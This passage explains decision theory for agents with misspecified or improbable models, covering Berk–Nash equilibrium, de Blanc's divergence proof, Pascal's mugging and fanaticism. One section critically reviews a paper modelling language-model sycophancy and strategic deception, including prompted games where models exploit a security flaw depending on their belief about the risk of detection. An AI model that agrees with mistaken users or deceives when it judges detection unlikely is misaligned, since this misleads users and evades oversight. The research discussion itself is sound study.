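Deliberate experiments could even make things worse. If she set the price by tossing a coin, the average drift would be −0.056 per customer, and she would become nearly certain of the flat model. If she then stopped experimenting and always charged 2, that model's best price, she would earn 0.50, less than she earns by switching back and forth.

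### When behaviour converges, cycles or locks in

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But in an example Yaw Nyarko gave in 1991, the agent's action never settles. In 2017 Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack worked out the long-run behaviour of an agent with two models and finitely many actions, including when it settles and when it doesn't.

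Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, obtain more general results by tracking the frequency of each action instead of the action itself. They first show that after many periods, whether or not the frequencies settle, the posterior is concentrated on models that fit almost as well as possible given the frequencies so far. Those models determine the next action, which changes the frequencies slightly, and a kind of differential equation can then approximate the process.

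In one example, the agent in effect guesses whether a round will end in 0 or 1 and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. It believes that each outcome has a fixed probability, but the probabilities actually depend on its guess, and whichever outcome it guesses occurs only a quarter of the time. If it guesses 0 too often, it sees mostly 1s and switches to guessing 1. In the long run it makes each guess half the time and believes that each outcome has probability one half, so it expects to win half the rounds even though it still wins only a quarter of them.

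In another example, each of three actions has its own typical outcome, but the agent believes its actions don't affect the outcome. It prefers the second action when it has mostly seen the first outcome, the third when it has mostly seen the second, and the first when it has mostly seen the third, so it cycles through the actions. Even the frequencies of the actions never settle, because each cycle takes longer than the last as the agent needs more new observations to outweigh its growing record.

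Behaviour converges when beliefs and actions reinforce each other. Consider a buyer who doesn't realise that owners of better goods hold out for higher prices. If she makes low offers, she gets poor goods, concludes that the goods are worth little, and goes on making low offers. Esponda and colleagues show that in problems of this kind, under some conditions, the agent almost surely ends up repeating one action. There may be several actions the agent could settle on, and the prior and early luck can determine which.

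| Agent | Action | Frequency of actions | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with two models | keeps switching | settles at 22% and 78% | keeps moving |
| Guesser | keeps switching | settles at one half each | settles |
| Agent with three actions | keeps switching | cycles | cycles |
| Buyer | settles | settles | settles |

Patience helps only with some of these problems. It can free an agent from an equilibrium that lasts only because the agent has never tried something else. Esponda and colleagues prove that if all the best-fitting models agree about the actions the agent takes, patience can remove equilibria but not add any. Under that condition, every equilibrium of a patient agent is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which assumes an agent that cares only about its next payoff.

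The theorem doesn't cover the seller, because at 22% her two models fit equally well and disagree about both prices, but the drift calculation still does. If she were patient, she would switch prices at a different weight, because charging 1 better distinguishes her models. But she would still charge 1 when nearly certain of the steep model and 2 when nearly certain of the flat one, so the log-odds would still have to balance and the share would still be 22%. Patient or not, she assumes that one of her models is true. Giacomo Lanzani studies an agent who does not make this assumption.

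### A theory of sycophancy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), confident falsehoods and strategic deception are rational responses to misspecified beliefs, and that better rewards alone will not reliably remove them.

Berk–Nash rationalizability is a looser concept than equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set in which each action is best under some belief that fits the data from some mixture of the set's actions. Neither of the seller's prices is an equilibrium by itself, but both are rationalizable, because the data from each price support a belief under which the other is best. Under certain conditions, any action an agent keeps returning to is rationalizable, but an action can be rationalizable even if no learning agent would keep taking it.

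In one model of sycophancy, an assistant can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake, and the user then approves or disapproves. The assistant assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, but the true probabilities need not add up to one. Suppose agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting wins it 90% of the time. An assistant that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, so it never tries correcting.

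| True chance of approval if the assistant agrees | True chance if it corrects | What the misspecified assistant does | What an assistant that knows both chances does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | corrects | corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | agrees | agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | can lock into either | corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | keeps switching | corrects |

Correcting is the only rationalizable action when it wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins approval less than half the time. If the assistant knows the true chances, correcting only needs to win approval more often than agreeing does.

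This follows from the assumptions, but the same misspecification can also produce honesty, because the mathematics is the same if we swap the two actions. If agreeing wins approval 90% of the time and correcting wins it 60% of the time, an assistant that knows this will always agree, while the misspecified one may settle permanently on correcting. Xu and colleagues get their result on confident falsehoods by relabelling the actions in the same model, so that result depends on the same assumption about θ.

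### What the experiments measured

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues ran games with Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. They did not train the models, which could learn only from a record of the last ten rounds included in their instructions.

In the sycophancy game, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to answer "AGREE" or "CORRECT". The researchers told it to maximise a user satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and to look at what had earned points so far. They varied the chance of approval for each answer over a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. They measured how often the model agreed in the last ten rounds and how often it switched.

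The results resembled the table. The models hardly ever agreed when only correcting usually won approval, and nearly always agreed when only agreeing did. When both were likely to win approval, the results varied widely between runs, and when both were unlikely to, the models switched most often. Xu and colleagues conclude that the experiments definitively rule out standard equilibrium models.

That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on comparing the misspecified assistant only with one that already knows the chances of approval. A third kind of assistant, whose model class contains the truth, could produce the same pattern. It estimates the two chances separately, starting from a uniform prior on each, chooses whichever reply currently looks better, and remembers only the last ten rounds. After agreeing ten times and getting six approvals, it estimates the chance of approval at 0.58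 for agreeing and 0.50 for the untried alternative, so it keeps agreeing, which is an ordinary failure to explore. When both chances are low, its estimate for the reply it is using soon falls below its estimate for the other, and it switches. It keeps switching because it forgets failures after ten rounds.

The two explanations make different predictions for some records. Suppose the last ten rounds contain eight agreements, six of them approved, and two corrections, both approved. The assistant with separate estimates puts the chance of approval at 0.70 for agreeing and 0.75 for correcting, so it corrects. The misspecified assistant sets θ at about 0.6 and agrees. The researchers recorded only the models' actions, so the data can't show which beliefs, if any, produced them. They could also have asked the models how likely each reply was to win approval. Agreeing is not a sign of wrong beliefs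 if the game does reward it.

### Deception and beliefs about risk

In the deception game, an honest report earned 10. Exploiting a security flaw earned 100 if it went undetected and lost 100 if it was caught. Exploiting is better on average when the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The theorem concerns an agent whose beliefs about this chance are restricted to some interval. The agent always exploits the flaw if the whole interval is below 0.45, however often it is caught, and never exploits it if the whole interval is above 0.45.

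The researchers tried to create these intervals with instructions. They told the "overconfident" models that the risk was below 10% and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the "pessimistic" ones that the risk was above 90% and that safety was their highest priority. They told a third group to estimate the risk from the record but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. The true risk ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again with ten runs of 50 rounds each. The researchers measured the share of exploits in the last 20 rounds.

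In all six families, the overconfident models exploited the flaw almost every time, even when detection was certain, and the pessimistic ones almost never did. This shows that the instructions controlled the behaviour, but it is no evidence that a model which deceives people without such instructions does so because it can't represent the possibility of being caught.

The third group exploited at intermediate rates and often continued to do so when the true risk was above 0.45. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation, because exploiting is rationalizable for an agent whose interval includes values on both sides of 0.45. But a Bayesian agent with a full memory would eventually stop in that case, because each exploit would give it more evidence about the risk and its estimate would rise above 0.45. The models in the experiment could forget, since after ten honest reports in a row their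 record no longer included any case of someone being caught.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing AI systems that cannot represent the beliefs that would make deception the better choice. For example, they suggest a separate risk-assessment component that can never output a chance of detection below some minimum. Their theorem supports this for fixed payoffs, but the threshold of 0.45 depends on the prize. If the prize is 1,000 instead of 100, an agent that puts the chance of being caught at 90% expects 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 from the exploit, the same as from an honest report. With any larger prize, an agent may still choose to deceive even if it cannot believe the risk is below 90%.

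## What happens when improbable models carry enormous stakes?

When an agent averages utility over models of the world, each model's influence on a decision depends on its posterior probability multiplied by what is at stake if it is true. A model with large enough stakes can therefore determine the agent's choice even when the agent is almost certain the model is false. If the class contains infinitely many models with higher and higher stakes, the expected utility may not exist.

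### When the average has no value

Suppose an agent has one model for each whole number n. The nth model has weight 2^−n, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they add up to 1. If the nth model is true, a certain action has utility 3^n. That model then contributes

$$2^{-n} \times 3^{n} = 1.5^{n}$$

to the action's expected utility. The first ten models have 99.9% of the weight and together contribute about 170. The next ten have less than 0.1% of the weight and contribute about 9,800. The total grows without limit, so the action's expected utility is infinite.

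Unbounded utility alone doesn't make the average diverge. If the nth model has weight 2^-n and the action has utility 1.5^n under it, that model contributes 0.75^n to the average, and the contributions sum to 3. The average diverges when utilities grow at least as fast as the weights shrink.

An agent cannot use expected utility to choose between two actions when both have infinite expected utility. If the second action yields one more unit of utility than the first under every model, it is better, but its expected utility is also infinite. So is the expected utility of tossing a coin and taking the first action only on heads.

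The problem is worse when utilities can be positive or negative, because the expected utility can then depend on the order in which the models are added. Suppose the nth model has probability 2^−n and gives an action a utility of 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even. The contributions are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ..., which add up to about 0.69 in that order. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives about 0.35 instead. Models have no natural order, so neither sum is the correct expected utility.

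### De Blanc's proof

Peter de Blanc proved that the average diverges for every agent with an unbounded computable utility function and a prior over all computable worlds, such as the universal prior. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), the world is an unknown function that takes a whole number, representing the agent's action, and returns another, representing the result. The agent has tried a finite number of actions and is considering a new one, k. The proof rests on three assumptions:

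- The class includes every computable function that fits the results so far.
- A program can calculate a positive lower limit on each hypothesis's prior probability from its number in a standard list of all programs.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as some computable function with no upper limit.

The proof constructs hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let B(j) be the largest result that any program numbered up to j returns for action k, leaving out programs that never finish. For any computable function f, B is larger than f infinitely often. If it weren't, we could add a constant to f and get a computable function F that is always larger than B. But we can write a program that computes its own number, m, and returns F(m). B(m) includes that program's result, so it is at least F(m), which contradicts F always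 being larger than B.

De Blanc then turns the program that achieves B(j) into a hypothesis about the world. For actions the agent has already tried, the hypothesis gives the known results. For any other action, it runs the program and returns the first result whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. This hypothesis is computable and fits all the evidence, so it belongs to the class.

The conversion is mechanical, so the lower limits on the probabilities of the converted hypotheses are computable too. Let q(j) be 1 divided by the smallest of these limits for programs numbered up to j, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. In each of those cases,

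$$\text{probability} \times |\text{utility}| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q(j)} \times B(j) \;\ge\; 1$$

The sum for action k therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge. The same is true of every other action the agent hasn't tried.

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the proof to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The abstract mentions "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption" without identifying it. This is probably the assumption that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, which de Blanc later calls perhaps the "most philosophically questionable". He compares it to supposing that a person cares about her perception of her family and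 friends rather than about them.

An agent whose hypothesis class is smaller than the 2007 theorem requires can have unbounded utility and a finite expected utility. One reader described such an agent in an online forum, proposing it as a counterexample to the theorem. He gave the ith hypothesis a probability of 3/4^i and capped its result, which was also the utility, at 2^i. Expected utility is then at most 3, although utility has no upper limit across the hypotheses. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its class leaves out functions that de Blanc's class must include. For any hypothesis in the reader's list, these are the other computable functions that agree with it about every action tried so far but give different results for the rest. The reader conceded the point.

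Another reader thought the second assumption was the strange one, because it requires a lower limit on a program's probability before anyone knows whether the program ever finishes. Dividing each hypothesis's weight by the utility at stake can keep expected utility finite, but it violates this assumption because calculating that utility means running a program that may never stop.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid his result: a utility function that doesn't depend only on perceptions, an uncomputable utility function, a smaller class of hypotheses, and a bounded utility function. He thinks the last may be the simplest.

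In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's rewards with a general utility function over its whole history. They show that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. With finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded, so expected utility cannot diverge. But a bounded function may not be continuous, and then there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if collected at step t, so it always does better by waiting one more step but gets nothing if it waits forever.

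### Pascal's mugging

One improbable model can cause trouble even when the average is finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, described such a case in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something better tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days of life.

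Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep the promise at 10⁻¹⁶. If utility is the number of happy days, the expected gain from paying is

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99$$

happy days, so the averaging rule tells him to pay. If Pascal had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have named a larger reward.

Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable, but this protects him against every offer only if his probability falls at least in proportion to the size of the promise. Under the universal prior, the probability doesn't fall that fast, because a short program can describe an enormous number. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens that unless he gets five dollars, he will simulate and kill so many people that the number has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. A special notation can express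 that number in a few symbols. If the hypothesis that he is telling the truth takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that he is lying, it is about 10³⁰¹ times less probable. That factor is negligible compared with the number of people.

The mugger might instead grant the happy days only if Pascal refuses, but this possibility seems unlikely to cancel out the first. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, the two probabilities would have to differ by less than 10⁻¹⁸ for Pascal to keep his wallet, and the mugger's own words seem likely to make a larger difference than that. Other muggers might also hear about Pascal's decision, which is a good practical reason not to pay, but a bigger promise can outweigh the loss of any finite number of wallets.

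An agent that sampled only a few thousand models from its posterior would almost certainly miss the one the mugger describes, but that accident of sampling would not be a reason to refuse the mugger's demand.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Giving up expected utility doesn't remove the problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning it by only 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had a chance below 10⁻²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

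Any theory that compares such gambles must imply that one of the trades should be rejected, that the last ticket is better than the first, or that a series of improvements can fail to lead to something better. Beckstead and Thomas call these options timidity, recklessness and non-transitivity. A theory is reckless if any sure payoff, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite payoff. It is timid if, for some payoff, no increase in its size can make up for a slight reduction in its probability. The averaging rule is reckless if the utility of finite payoffs has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

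Timidity is harder to defend than it first appears. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. On a timid theory, this might be no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Beckstead and Thomas then change the machine in 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in the same 99% of the cases where the machine works, and reduces it by one in the other 1%. The final machine has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every step looks like a large improvement, but the timid theory implies that at least one of them is not an improvement.

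A reckless theory conflicts with another plausible principle, that no gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Given any payoff, the theory lets us choose a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for sure, then a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for sure, and so on, halving the chance each time. A gamble that gives a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth and so on is then better than any payoff it could yield. Someone who had just played would want to swap her winnings, whatever they were, for another turn. Under weak further assumptions, a reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff.

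Beckstead and Thomas find problems with both options and do not choose between them. A summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position called permissivism, in which preferences are incomplete, so a person may have no settled ranking between a sure thing and a tiny chance of something vastly better. Permissivism avoids commitment to either option, but it gives no guidance to a person who has to choose.

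### A defence of following tiny probabilities

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, for moral decisions. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. There is a tiny chance that the research will allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against the research but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

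Wilkinson also answers Bradley Monton's argument that people live only once. Choosing by the average outcome works well over many repeated gambles, but nobody makes enough decisions in one life to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to succeed. Wilkinson replies that in morality the results of everyone's decisions add up. This reply works only with a huge number of people. If ten billion people each took a separate gamble with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of success, the chance that even one of them succeeded would be about one in a million.

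Wilkinson has a stronger argument, which philosophers call the Egyptology objection. If someone's ranking of two options depends on the total value in the world, she may need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. That seems absurd, since she can't affect what happened there. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept this dependence or fail to rank options the way she already knows she would if she learned more. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument against objections from Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

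### The dismal theorem

An average can also diverge when the models differ in only one number. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published an example, which he called the dismal theorem, and applied it to climate change.

Suppose an economist wants to know the expected loss from low consumption in the future. Let c be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let the loss be 1/c, which grows without limit as c approaches zero. The logarithm of c follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If she knows σ, the expected loss is

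$$e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

which is about 1.02 when σ is 0.2.

If she has to estimate σ from data, she must average the expected loss over σ's possible values. The expected loss is finite for each value, but under the usual priors for σ the average is infinite after any finite amount of data, because the loss eventually grows faster with σ than the weight shrinks. After 100 observations, for example, doubling an already large σ divides its likelihood by about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. But if σ doubles from 20 to 40, the expected loss rises from e²⁰⁰ to e⁸⁰⁰, a factor of about 10²⁶⁰.

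Weitzman's theorem concerns how much people should give up today for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to be available in the future. He assumed a minimum level of consumption and showed that, for the same reason, this amount grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on losses growing without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who weighed ruin that way would pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk of an asteroid impact. If consumption can never fall below 1% of today's level, the loss in the example is at most 100 and its average is finite.

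When data are scarce, the expected loss can still depend heavily on the choice of minimum. With two observations, both of size 0.2, and a common prior for σ, the expected loss is about 1.2 if the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, about 4.3 if it is 0.01%, and more than 100 if it is one millionth. With 100 observations, changing the minimum from 1% to 0.01% makes almost no difference.

An infinite value for the first guaranteed unit also doesn't mean people should give up everything. Once they have put aside any guaranteed amount s, the loss can't exceed 1/s, so its average is finite. Cutting emissions might not provide such a guarantee, because the worst outcomes could happen anyway.

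### Four remedies on the same example

The table applies four remedies to Pascal's decision and to the infinite list of models, treating 3^n as a number of happy days.

| Remedy | Value of paying the mugger | Average over the infinite list |
|---|---|---|
| None | +99 | infinite |
| Limit utility to 30,000 | about −1 | about 137 |
| Ignore the most extreme 1/1,024 of probability at each end | −1 | about 170 |
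| Divide each model's weight by the happy days at stake | about −1 | 5 |
| Compare actions model by model | +99 | infinite compared with doing nothing |

### Limiting utility

In the table, x happy days have a utility of

$$u(x) = \frac{30{,}000\,x}{30{,}000 + x}$$

The first few days count almost fully, but no number of days has a utility above 30,000, the number of days in a long life. The expected utility of the mugger's promise is therefore less than 30,000 × 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal keeps his wallet. This works only if the limit is low enough for the probability involved. If the limit were 10¹⁸, the promised days would have a utility of 5 × 10¹⁷, and Pascal would pay.

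Kenneth Arrow and other economists defended bounded utility. Peter Fishburn proved that anyone who satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates must have a bounded utility function. Someone who thinks every extra life matters as much as the last therefore has to give up at least one of the postulates.

With this function, someone who is sure of three million happy days would refuse to exchange them for a 99% chance of any larger number. The sure days have a utility of about 29,703, and the gamble's expected utility can't exceed 29,700.

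The Egyptology objection also applies. Suppose a rescuer assigns a utility of 100v/(100 + v) to a world in which v good lives ever exist. The limit of 100 is unrealistically low to keep the numbers simple. She can save 50 people for certain or take a 40% chance of saving 200. She should save the 50 if fewer than 100 other good lives ever exist and gamble if more do, even though she can't affect any of those lives. She could avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference her own action makes, but Beckstead and Thomas point to objections to that approach too.

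Bounded utility can still favor some long shots. Suppose that history books describe a million good past lives, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the books are fraudulent and there were no such lives. A rescuer with the same utility function can choose an option that saves one person only if the books are fraudulent, which is worth about 10⁻⁶, or one that saves 50 people only if the books are accurate, which is worth about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The rescuer should therefore choose the first option, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past.

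They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. An extra year of a miserable life doesn't seem to matter less after many such years. An agent with a lower limit on utility could become almost indifferent to further harm once things were bad enough.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton and Nicholas Smith have more recently defended versions of this view. Pascal would ignore the mugger if he treated probabilities below one in a billion as zero.

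If someone ignores probabilities below a threshold, their choices depend on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose a dam can fail in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and a failure would cost 100,000. The total chance of failure is about one in 1,000, so an inspection that prevents it is worth about 100. An operator who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 will pay for the inspection if she lists "dam failure" as one possibility, but if she lists the 1,000 faults separately, she will ignore them all. Repeated decisions cause the same problem. A one-in-ten-million risk on each car journey adds up to about one in 200 over 50,000 journeys, but a driver who applies the threshold to each journey will never wear a seatbelt.

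Beckstead and Thomas describe, but do not endorse, a better version called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end except to break ties. Splitting a dam failure into 1,000 equally bad versions no longer matters, because they all rank equally. The operator still ignores the whole risk if its total probability is smaller than the ignored share.

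If the agent ignores the top 1/1,024 of the probability in the infinite list, it keeps the first ten models and the average is about 170. If it ignores the top 1/16,384, it keeps the first 14 and the average is about 873. Tail discounting therefore makes the average finite, but the size of the average depends on the threshold, and nobody has a good reason to choose one threshold over another.

There is also a jump at the threshold. Any positive payoff with a probability just above it is at least as good as a payoff of any size with a probability just below it. A chance of creating one good life could then be as good as a chance, smaller by a trillionth of a percent, of creating 10⁸⁰ of them.

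Smith defends a threshold by arguing that people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so if they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that if imprecision allows people to ignore probabilities below ε, it should also allow them to ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, until they may ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also doesn't stop the mugger, because when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, it sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one.

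### Giving less weight to models with high stakes

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why larger threats might be less credible. If one person can decide the fate of 10¹⁸ others, very few people can be in that person's position. Someone who doesn't know whether she is the one who decides should therefore start with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ that she is. Because this probability falls in proportion as the number of people rises, the expected number she affects no longer grows with the size of the mugger's threat.

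This works against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people, but not against Bostrom's, who promises the happy days to Pascal himself. The table uses a cruder penalty that divides a model's weight by the number of happy days at stake, whoever gets them. The nth weight in the infinite list then falls from 2^−n to 6^−n. After the agent rescales the weights to add up to 1, the average becomes 5.

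Yudkowsky objected that someone who uses Hanson's penalty may be unable to believe a claim despite overwhelming evidence. A person with a prior of 10⁻¹⁸ needs about 60 independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, to reach even odds, and she may be able to collect them. But the number of people in Yudkowsky's example makes the prior so small that no evidence a human could collect would be enough, even if she watched the mugger open a door into another universe.

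The cruder penalty also makes beliefs depend on values. Two people with the same evidence would assign different probabilities to the same disaster if one of them cared more about its victims. But how much someone cares about an event is no evidence that it will happen, which is the usual reason for separating probability from utility.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more modest argument in 2011, that people should adjust a rough estimate of a charity's benefits towards what they would expect of charities in general. Suppose the good that charities do per dollar follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a speculative estimate puts one charity at 1,000, with a standard error of 1,000. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives an expected value of about 1.001, so the estimate hardly matters. This approach uses ordinary evidence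 about charities instead of an arbitrary penalty, but it depends on a prior that gives extreme values almost no weight. If the prior allows a few charities to be a million times better than average, a speculative estimate can matter a lot.

### Comparing actions by differences

The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008 that agents should compare two actions under each model first, then average the differences. Between actions a and b, the agent calculates

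$$\sum_M P(M) \times \big[\text{utility of } a \text{ under } M - \text{utility of } b \text{ under } M\big]$$

If a has one more unit of utility than b under every model in the infinite list, the sum is exactly 1 and the agent chooses a. The agent doesn't need a utility bound or a probability threshold, and it makes the same choices as before whenever both averages are finite.

For that reason, the method doesn't resolve Pascal's mugging, where both averages are finite and paying is still better by 99 happy days. It also works only when the enormous stakes are the same for both actions and cancel out. Suppose two people hold tickets for separate but identical gambles, each with an infinite average. The tickets are equally good, but the method can't help them decide whether to swap, because the difference between their winnings has no defined average.

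De Blanc's proof needs only a small change to cover differences in utility between actions. His hypotheses return a result with enormous utility for every action the agent hasn't tried. The class also contains hypotheses that return such a result for only one of those actions and an ordinary result for the others. The sum of utility differences between that action and another untried one then has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it doesn't converge either.

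## How can an agent allow for models it has not thought of?

Pascal could weigh the mugger's story because the mugger told it to him. The reservoir operator cannot weigh the possibility that a landslide has blocked her river upstream if nobody has thought of it. She can reserve some probability for whatever she has missed, but she has no model for calculating each action's expected utility in that case.

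### A weight of zero stays at zero

A model that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 0.01 chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. If she gave the two hypotheses equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 visits, so she starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and would turn positive for any dish.

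If she had included contaminated strips from the start, with the same prior as the other two hypotheses, they would now be 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. She left them out, which in effect gave them zero weight, so more positive tests would only make her more certain that the kitchen is careless.

### Reserving weight for the unknown

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that an open-minded agent should include a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed models is true. A catch-all is hard to use because it has no other content. It doesn't specify a probability for heavy rain, so it has no likelihood and Bayes' rule can't update its weight. It also doesn't specify a probability for a flood, so the agent has no expected utility for it to put into the average.

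Suppose the operator, with no rain report and a flood cost of 100, gives the catch-all a weight of 5% and scales her other weights down to make room. Let q be the unknown chance of a flood under the catch-all if she holds the water. Holding is then worth

$$-100 \times (0.95 \times 0.08 + 0.05\,q) = -7.6 - 5q$$

Releasing is worth −10, as long as it also prevents a flood under the catch-all. She should therefore release if q is above 0.48 and hold if it is below, but q depends on possibilities she has not thought of. Even the −10 is doubtful, because the released water might do damage she has also failed to imagine.

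Sometimes the unknown numbers don't change the best action, and an agent can check for this by trying their extreme values. After heavy rain, the catch-all's weight could be anywhere from 0 to about 17%, depending on how likely the rain was under it. Even at 17%, and with no chance of a flood under the catch-all, holding is worth −13.1, so she releases. Without a rain report, holding is best for every value of q if the catch-all's weight is below about 2.2%. The check works here because no outcome has a utility below −100, and it fails if something unimagined could be far worse than a flood.

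Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection to the catch-all in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They argue that "none of the above" makes sense only against a full set of possibilities, which the agent doesn't have. They concede that the objection may be too strong, since people often have beliefs about things they can't define precisely. They also doubt that rationality requires every agent to have a catch-all, and think a formal model of belief should leave that question open.

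The philosopher John Earman had a different worry, that each new theory takes its prior from the catch-all and leaves less for later ones. If the operator started with 5% and every new model took half of what was left, the catch-all would have only about 0.005% after ten models. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a definite weight, as Shimony himself advised. That works for comparing theories, but the operator needs a definite weight to calculate an average.

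### The record of missed theories

History gives some idea of how large that weight should be. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether light had to be either particles or waves, or might be something else. Physicists later adopted a quantum theory of light that fits neither description.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that such gaps are normal in fundamental science, and called the missing theories unconceived alternatives. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He argues that Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later biologists took seriously. If scientists have repeatedly missed such theories, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

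One reply is that science now has far more people and better methods, so earlier failures may be a poor guide. Another is that much of an old theory usually survives in its successor. Engineers still design dams with Newton's mechanics, even though relativity has replaced it as a fundamental theory.

For a decision, the second reply matters more, because the operator can ignore a missing theory if it would give the same flood probabilities as her own models. A better guide for her is how often decisions like hers have gone wrong for reasons nobody had listed. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed something similar, which was to base the catch-all's probability on the agent's past experience of missing things. If comparable dams had faced an unlisted danger in one case out of twenty, and holding the water had led to a flood in 40% of those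 cases, she could use a weight of 5% and a q of 0.4. Holding would then be worth −9.6, and she would hold. She would still have to judge which dams were comparable, and the next surprise could be worse than any on record.

### Adding a fourth model

Once the agent has thought of a new model, it has to find a weight for it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed:

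$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

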